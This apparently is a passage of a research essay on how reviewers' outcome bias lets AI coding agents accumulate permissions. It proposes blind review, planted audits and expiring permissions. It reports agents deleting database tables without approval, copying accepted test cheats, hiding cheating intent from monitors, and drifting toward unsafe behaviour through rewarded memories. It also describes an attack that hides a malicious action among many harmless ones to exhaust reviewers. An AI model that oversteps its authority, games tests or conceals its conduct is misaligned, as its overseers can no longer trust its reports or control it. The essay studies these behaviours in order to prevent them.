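People could hardly tell the two assistants apart until they learned whether the product had the feature they needed. The second assistant also left them better off by an objective measure based on whether the product met their requirement and how much they paid. So in this experiment, raters who knew the result trained a more honest assistant.

Liang and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues can both be right, because some results help a rater judge what an agent did, while others reflect luck. The television's resolution was settled before the assistant described it, so a rater who later learns the resolution can see that the statement was false and judge the assistant's behaviour more accurately. But when someone takes a gamble, a rater who uses the result is judging their luck.

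The result of deleting the table may add evidence about the agent's care, depending on what the agent reports. If it reports that it searched the code for references and a billing job then fails, the failure casts doubt on the report. If it admits that it never looked, the result adds nothing about how careful it was.

Simulating many results for each action would average out luck, but the ratings would also have to reflect how bad the harm was. Suppose deleting a table saves $2 of storage but has a 1% chance of causing $500 of damage, for an average loss of $3. If a rater scores each result in dollars, the agent will learn not to delete the table. A rater who can only accept or reject might accept 99% of the runs with a deletion but only 97% of those without one, because some users wanted a tidier project. Training on those verdicts would favour deletion despite the average loss.

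The two groups still disagree about which danger matters more. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can discourage flattery within a single answer, but warn that it brings back schemes in which one step sets up another, so they would rather deal with flattery by other means. Liang and colleagues tested short conversations, where such schemes had little room to develop. A coding agent can misreport its work and take gambles, so it may make sense to tell raters whether its claims were true but not whether its gambles paid off.

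### What the agent remembers

Some agents save notes on past tasks and consult them for similar ones. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent that stores highly rated runs may turn what worked in one setting into a general strategy. If an engineer accepts a run without noticing that the agent deleted a table, the agent's note might read "removed old-looking table, user accepted", and the agent may follow it when it finds the next such table.

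Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent with this kind of memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The simulation used a single model, so it shows that one approval can have this effect but not how often it does. In a separate test of 40 invented cases, seven models acted against the interests of users or businesses 71.8% of the time on average when given memories of past success, and never without them. Telling the models to treat the memories only as a reference reduced the average to 51.4%.

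Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, come closer to isolating the effect of approval. They gave nine models memories that mixed sound and misleading advice, then ran three rounds of related tasks. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe answers that were inconvenient. Averaged across the results reported for each model, the share of unsafe responses rose from about 75% in the first round to 88% in the third, compared with a rise from 76% to 80% without the user's reactions. The researchers made the user biased on purpose, so the experiment measures how biased approval affects an agent but can't show how biased real users are.

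One error in Xie and colleagues' benchmark is remembering one-time consent as lasting permission. Anthropic's classifier sometimes made a similar mistake, treating approval of one action as consent to another. A memory is easier to correct than a trained habit. When Xie and colleagues gave the models a tool for correcting misleading memory entries, most did better, though unsafe responses remained common.

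### What other agents see

An approval can also affect agents that had nothing to do with the original task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed to report an impossible task and forbidden to write code aimed at particular tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule.

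Agents working in teams could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The system automatically labeled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members broke the rule even though the file was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, which let agents know that only results would be checked. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty file and no such sentence.

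Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The second result fits the fourth premise, since withdrawing an approval undid only part of its effect.

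The 34% is harder to interpret because it isn't clear how many of those agents would have cheated without seeing an example. Among agents that saw no example, the cheating rate ranged from 0% to 44% across Vaid's experiments, partly because some instructions mentioned acceptance and others didn't.

When a reviewer accepts a cheat, other agents seem to get both permission to cheat and a method for doing it. The permission comes from the label, which is why agents respond so differently to the same code when its label changes. But a rejected cheat still contains code that passes the faulty test, so agents can copy it even when they know that the reviewer objected.

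The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. They also depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on small open models could pass cheating on to stronger closed ones. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often in those tests than an OpenAI model did, so Opus 5.5's result doesn't extend to all Claude models.

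The effect of accepting a cheat may not last long if agents start afresh. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty file after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one accepted. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Why rejection alone is not enough

Even if the engineer notices the deleted table, rejects the change and restores the data, the project's history may still show how the deletion made a test pass, and the next agent to read it may do the same. The engineer would also have to remove the example or attach a warning. Vaid did not test removal. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabeled and 82% when it had been accepted.

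Rejection can also backfire as a training signal, because an agent can avoid it by hiding what it does. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, since the model still hid nationality when a coding mistake rewarded mentioning it. If an agent does learn to hide its overreach, reviewers will reject less of its work, and its record will look better even though it behaves the same way.

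## Review designs that could prevent the drift

A company can counter the drift by changing how reviewers reach a verdict, so that a good result influences them less, or by changing what follows from a verdict, so that approving one action doesn't widen the agent's permissions. Experiments in medicine, auditing and scientific publishing have tested several designs of the first kind. Support for the second kind comes mostly from argument, along with some recent measurements of AI systems.

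### Hiding the result

In a blind review of the deleted table, the reviewer would receive the log up to the deletion, without the test results or anything later. In a milder version, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the result. Both designs target the first premise by preventing the result from influencing the verdict.

Hiding outcomes from reviewers makes them stricter about successes only if good results had made them lenient. The average ratings in the Dutch study of emergency care showed little sign of such leniency, but *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* also reports how many doctors considered the care adequate.

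| Case, and quality of care as defined beforehand | Good ending | No ending given | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Knowing that the patient did well seems to have increased doctors' leniency most when the care was worst. In the chest pain case, doctors who knew of the good outcome were three times as likely to accept poor care as doctors who weren't told the outcome. They also put the risk of a bad outcome at 38%, compared with 49%. The researchers didn't separately test the difference between these two groups, and with about 64 doctors in each, the gap in acceptance in the chest pain case amounts to roughly ten people. Still, we would expect this pattern from the first premise, and it appears where leniency would do the most damage.

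In a larger test, two orthopaedic journals sent reviewers an invented manuscript in 2008 and 2009 that reported either a positive result or no difference between treatments. Among the 210 reviewers who replied, 97.3% of those with the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of the others. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer of the planted errors, an average of 0.41 against 0.85, although both versions contained the same errors. A later experiment with submissions to a 2015 conference found a smaller effect than most earlier ones, according to Discover, perhaps because the participants were unusually aware of the problem. These results suggest that people look less hard for faults in work that ended well, but they don't show what reviewers would do with the result hidden.

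Blinding can also keep reviewers from judging an agent too harshly. Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice* describes a study in which 31 radiologists read six scans without knowing that one came from a lawsuit. Four paid experts had reported a fractured vertebra and a 1-millimetre widening of a joint in that scan, but none of the 31 radiologists saw either. The experts may have been more perceptive, or they may have known from later scans where to look. Mixing the disputed scan with ordinary ones kept the radiologists from guessing which patient had come to harm, and a company could do the same with agents' logs.

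The main difficulty with blinding is practical. *Expert Witness Blinding Strategies to Mitigate Bias in Radiology Malpractice Cases* (2014), a literature review, concludes that blinding can greatly reduce many biases in expert testimony. But MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* considers it impractical in most of medicine because of the nature of medical records. It makes an exception for radiology, where the dispute is usually about how to read an image. An agent's log is more like a scan than like other medical records, since software can cut it off at any line. But the engineer who set the task has usually already seen the test pass, so blind review needs a second person.

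### Warnings, training and accountability

It would be easier to tell reviewers to ignore an action's outcome. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson et al., 2002) tested this approach on people judging whether an auditor had been negligent. A plain warning about outcome bias was only weakly effective, but two stronger instructions reduced the bias significantly. One stressed that judging a decision by its outcome is a mistake in reasoning, and the other stressed how serious the evaluation was. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) also reports some success with judges. Both studies were about lawsuits over auditors' failures, where the worry is that evaluators are too harsh, so the same instructions might not make reviewers stricter about actions that turned out well.

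van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, are more pessimistic and consider cautioning reviewers ineffective. They also asked the supervisors of trainee doctors to score each case again after writing out its good and bad points. The scores didn't change. Having to explain a verdict is therefore no substitute for reaching it before the result is known.

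Warnings may not help model judges either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how a score from an earlier evaluation affects a model's own score. The researchers tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning with only one model on one numerical task, and neither reduced the effect. A company that wants a second opinion from a model should not show it the earlier score.

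General training for reviewers has a poor record. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. They sent the reviewers papers that each contained nine planted major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training had only a slight effect on later ones. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training and finds no improvement in the quality of reviews, though the trials varied a lot.

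Companies could also change whether they hold people accountable for how things turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they decided (process accountability). Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance. People did better under process accountability on simple tasks (by 0.96 standard deviations) and under outcome accountability on complex ones (by 0.48). These averages are uncertain because the results varied widely and the paper lists identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error.

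Three of the experiments had people judge how well others would perform in a job, but none had them review a decision that someone else had already made. An experiment in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* is closer to the problem of overreach. People investing on someone else's behalf made more self-serving choices when they expected to explain the outcome and fewer when they expected to explain their process. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that neither kind of accountability reduced bias in people's moral judgments.

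The practical argument for process accountability in reviewing agents is that outcomes seldom reveal a bad review. As long as nothing breaks, a reviewer who never opens a log looks as good as a careful one, but a manager can check whether the reviewer opened it.

### Criteria and records

If the engineer's team decides in advance what makes a deletion acceptable, a reviewer can judge it by something other than its result. The team might require a request that covers the deletion, a search for references to the table and a tested backup. The agent in the running example met none of these requirements, even though the test passed.

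Without such criteria, reviewers tend to apply their own tolerance for risk. When Turan had a model play three kinds of reviewer, the three agreed only moderately on which actions were safe (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Someone also has to compare the work with the criteria, because people don't always follow them. Medical researchers state in a protocol what a trial will measure, but *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* cites a project that checked 67 trials in leading journals and found that 58 reported different outcomes from those in the protocol.

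Strict criteria can also penalise harmless habits. In one comparison in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a model judge preferred the customer service agent that scored nine points lower on the benchmark, because the judge marked the other agent down for a procedural habit that the benchmark did not score. The benchmark checks only the final state of the database, so the judge may have been wrong to penalise the habit, or it may have detected a real problem that the benchmark missed.

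Reviewers also need a record of what the agent did. A judge who sees only the agent's final message can't detect a fault that leaves the message unchanged, as Mohammadi showed with refunds. But removing the message may achieve little. Li randomly varied whether judges who could already see the agent's code also saw its final message, and found no measurable effect on how often they accepted failed work.

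Sun and colleagues built a tool to organise long records of an agent's work. It groups each action with the request behind it and the response that followed, and links to the original log. In real sessions where a user had objected to something, the tool raised the average share in which models pointed to the relevant evidence from 51% to 56%. All eight models tested improved, but even the best one still missed the evidence in more than a third of these sessions.

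### Reviewers with nothing to gain

An engineer who rejects an agent's work may have to redo it, so a reviewer from outside the team should be less tempted to approve it. The best evidence that independence matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% were.

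For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other agencies recheck some of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors then falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But it does provide experimental evidence that stricter review changes the behaviour under review, which the police records could not. However, the plants had a regulator to fear, whereas a coding agent will behave differently only if the reviewer's verdict changes its permissions, instructions or training.

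Independence is harder to arrange for model reviewers. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites research showing that models favour their own outputs, which is a reason to use a different model from the one that runs the agent. Human outsiders may not know relevant facts, such as that a billing job reads the table once a quarter. They can ask the engineer about such facts before reaching a verdict, provided the engineer doesn't tell them the result.

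### Looking where nothing went wrong

Most organisations investigate failures, so reviewers rarely see guesses that happened to work. Reviewing near misses would help with the second premise by showing reviewers overreach that did no harm.

Van Sassen and colleagues used two versions of each case, in which a trainee made the same mistake but the patient either recovered, making it a near miss, or was harmed. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. Supervisors gave the near misses higher marks, but the form also asked for points to improve, and they still named 1.80 faults per near miss, compared with 2.35 after harm. People can evidently find much of what was wrong with a lucky decision if someone makes them look.

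*Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* suggests asking after a success, "Did we get this right for the right reasons?" This is an opinion rather than a tested method, but an engineer whose test has just passed could usefully ask the same question.

Nothing signals a near miss when it happens, so a company has to sample the agent's actions to find them. If 2% of the actions are near misses, a random sample of 100 will include at least one about 87% of the time. For the same effort, the company would find more of the serious ones by checking every deletion, payment and outgoing message, plus a small random share of all other actions.

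### Planting bad actions

A company can measure how many bad actions reviewers miss, which an approval rate doesn't show, by planting some in the logs they review. Someone alters copies of real logs so that each contains one clear breach of the criteria, mixes them with unaltered logs and counts how many breaches the reviewers catch. Schroter and colleagues did the same with errors in scientific papers.

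Suppose a team's reviewers approve 97% of the agent's real actions and catch 20 of 50 bad actions the team planted. Their detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%.

Let *q* be the share of real actions that reviewers reject, here 3%. Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the share of sound actions that they wrongly reject, and *e* the unknown share of actions that are bad. Then

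*q* = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*, so *e* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If reviewers never reject a sound action, *e* is 3% / 40%, or 7.5%. Out of 1,000 actions, 75 are bad, and reviewers reject 30 of them and approve 45. If they instead wrongly reject 2% of sound actions, most of the rejections are mistakes and they approve far fewer bad actions.

| Detection rate | Bad actions approved per 1,000, if no sound action is rejected | The same, if 2% of sound actions are rejected |
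|---|---|---|
| 28% | 77 | 28 |
| 40% | 45 | 16 |
| 54% | 26 | 9 |

The 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with 9 to 77 bad approvals per 1,000 actions, and the range would be wider if *f* could take other values. To narrow it, the team also has to plant many sound actions. Mohammadi's best model judge wrongly flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true rate of wrong flags could still have been as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs had a fault, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

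The formula also helps interpret Anthropic's figures on prior approval. If users caught only 13.6% of bad requests, as the hired testers did, and never refused a sound one, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all requests were bad. That is hard to believe. Many of the commands users refused were probably safe but unwanted.

A team can use the same 50 logs to test its reviewers for outcome bias by telling them that nothing broke in 25 cases and that something failed in the other 25. If the reviewers catch 6 of the first set and 14 of the second, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. A further set with no stated outcome would show whether the reviewers were too lenient about successes or too harsh about failures.

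Planted actions take time to write and review, and they show how well reviewers catch real overreach only if they are about as hard to spot. Reviewers who know the tests are coming may also work harder than usual, although a company might welcome the extra effort. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of 40% would take about 370 planted actions, so smaller tests give a less precise estimate.

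### Keeping a verdict from becoming a permission

Even accurate reviewers approve most of what a good agent does, so the third premise needs its own remedy. The simplest remedy is to ask two separate questions, "Was this right?" and "May the agent do this again?", and to change the agent's permissions only when someone answers the second.

Asking separate questions won't by itself remove the influence of results. In Baron and Hershey's card experiment, students became more willing to let a lucky classmate choose for them, even though they still rated the classmate as average. An engineer who has just seen a test pass might likewise answer the permission question too generously. It would be better to decide on permissions at another time, based on the agent's record on that type of action, and preferably to have someone else decide. This is less convenient, since an engineer who wants to stop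 being asked about a test script has to wait.

Approval can also be narrower. Ratification covers a particular act and requires knowledge of the material facts, and software could apply both limits. The engineer would see a list of actions compiled from the log, such as "changed two test files" and "deleted one database table", and could accept the first and reverse the second instead of accepting the whole task with one button. The program would store what the engineer saw along with the answer. If the list omitted the deletion, the deletion would remain unreviewed, and neither the agent nor a later reader could treat it as approved.

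This depends on the list being complete, so it shouldn't come from the agent's account. The list also has to be short, or engineers will accept everything on it without reading it. Grouping routine edits into one line and giving each destructive action a separate line would help.

### Permissions that lapse

A standing permission usually lasts until someone removes it, which few people have a reason to do. If it expired after, say, 90 days, the user would have to decide whether it was still worth having. Expiry works against the fourth premise because permissions would shrink by default. But renewal could become another prompt to click through, so it makes sense to let narrow permissions last longer than broad ones.

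The evidence is better for ending a permission when the underlying model changes. Li used the same three model judges to assess 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software problems, and found that the judges' errors depended on the version. When Li corrected their scores using error rates measured on the previous version, the error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. After adjusting for task difficulty, Li also found that the judges wrongly accepted more of the failed work of more capable agents. Capability and false acceptance were again closely correlated (0.94) in a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent.

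A new model can therefore make the old record obsolete, because both the agent's error rate and the reviewers' ability to notice its errors may have changed. Li's judges were models, and people might not show the same pattern, but it would be unwise to assume that a detection rate of 40% will stay the same after an upgrade. Measuring both again is considerable work for a company that changes models every few weeks. The company could shorten the process by rerunning a fixed set of tasks and repeating the audit only for the riskiest permissions.

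### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a more formal version of this idea, an autonomy certificate that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. They define five levels by the user's role, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the agent or switch it off.

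To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew it after changing the model or adding a tool that can alter a database, though renewal could be faster for minor changes.

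Certificates would weaken the third premise, because a user's approvals could not raise the agent's maximum level of autonomy. But nobody has shown that certificates work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest finding an agent's level by testing how little help it needs to reach a set rate of success. An agent that deletes tables while getting a test to pass would do well on that measure, so the assessment would also have to count overreach. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also allow for-profit companies to issue certificates. If developers could choose and pay the certifier, the scheme would have the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

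### Widening and narrowing by rule

Permissions could grow only when an audit shows that the agent's error rate on that type of action is low enough. The length of record this requires depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. By the rule of three, 300 actions without a detected error support a rate of detected errors below about 1%. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the limit on all errors is 1% / 0.40, or 2.5%. If they catch 28%, it is 3.6%. A team with careless reviewers therefore needs a much longer record before it can safely widen the agent's permissions, which gives it a reason to improve its reviewing.

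To block the fourth premise, permissions should also narrow automatically after overreach, whether or not it did harm. In the earlier model of authority, two agents each overstepped in 5% of their actions, but one did visible harm ten times as often. When only visible harm halved their authority, that agent settled at about 198 units and the other at about 1,998. If every detected overreach halves authority instead, and reviewers check every action and detect 40% of overreaches, both agents lose authority after 2% of their actions and settle at about 98 units. If reviewers check only one action in ten, both settle at about 998 units, which is higher but still gives no advantage to the agent whose mistakes are harder to see.

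As the police records show, automatic narrowing gives an engineer a reason not to record an adverse verdict if it would take away a tool the engineer relies on. Someone else should make the finding, and the restriction should be small enough for the engineer to tolerate. After the deleted table, for example, the agent might have to ask before deleting anything but remain free to edit tests. Reviewers will sometimes be wrong too, so engineers need a way to appeal based on the facts of the case, not on its good outcome.

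### The deleted table, reviewed again

Suppose the engineer's company has adopted most of these designs. The agent fixes the test, deletes the table and reports success. Because the log contains a deletion, the program cuts it off at that command, mixes it with a few unrelated logs, some of them planted, and sends them all to a reviewer on another team.

The reviewer checks the log against the company's criteria. Nobody asked for a deletion, and the agent never searched for references or looked for a backup. She records that the action was wrong and explains why in one sentence. She learns only afterward that the test passed and nothing broke. She may add a comment, but her original verdict stays on file.

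The engineer separately decides what to do with the results. He keeps the fix and, after confirming that nothing uses the table, leaves it deleted. The record, the agent's saved notes and the project's history all describe this as accepting the result of an unapproved action, so that another agent doesn't treat the deletion as an example to follow.

From then on the agent must ask before deleting any data. It can regain permission to delete without asking after a set number of deletions in which reviewers find no breach, and the count restarts if the company changes the model. If the billing job had failed, the engineer would have had to restore a table, but the verdict and the new restriction would have been the same.

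### What it costs

An agent might take 1,000 actions a week, of which ten are destructive. Checking those ten, 20 others chosen at random and five planted ones would take reviewers just under three hours a week, at five minutes per action. After ten weeks, they would have checked 50 planted actions. That time is justified for an agent that saves its users several days of work a week, but not for a hobbyist's weekend project, where a sandbox without access to anything valuable is a better choice.

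Using models to review the logs is cheaper but still requires trustworthy labels. In Li's comparison of agent versions, adding a model's verdicts to 80 tasks with known results narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

More review isn't always safer, either. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, and after ℓ reviews has a reliability of

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

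With *C* at 25, the reviewer's reliability drops by two percentage points with each review after the 25th, until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Even with *C* at 50, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72% let 22% through. An attacker could exploit the drop in reliability by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

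Turan assumed that reviewers catch fewer problems as a session goes on, so a company should measure whether its own reviewers do by comparing how many planted actions they catch early and late in a session. It should then set a daily limit on reviews at the point where detection starts to fall.

### When the result should count

Hiding results from the reviewer withholds some relevant information, such as a failure that casts doubt on what the agent reported. If she instead records a verdict before seeing the result, she can still change it afterward, but she has to identify what the result revealed about the agent's conduct. For example, she could change her verdict because the job's failure shows that the search can't have covered the billing code, but not just because the action turned out fine.

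Results are also the only way to learn how risky a type of action is. A company needs to count how many deleted tables were needed later before it can write sensible criteria for deleting them. It should use that count, which can cover hundreds of cases, when it next revises the rules, but not to change the verdict on any one deletion.

### Actions that can't be undone

None of these designs prevents the first irreversible mistake. If an agent deletes a production database and a blind, independent and well-trained reviewer condemns the action the next morning, the review can only prevent later deletions. Irreversible actions need approval beforehand or, since people approve carelessly, a technical barrier that keeps the agent from taking them.

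Sometimes a company can make the action reversible instead. When the agent deletes a table, the database could rename it and keep the contents. The billing job would still fail, but the engineer could restore the table in seconds. The database has to keep the contents for longer than harm takes to appear, so for a job that runs once a quarter, 30 days would be too short and 120 would be enough. The same approach works for email, which the system can hold for ten minutes before sending. It doesn't work for a password that the agent has already posted on a public website, because the company can only change the password and hope that nobody used it first.
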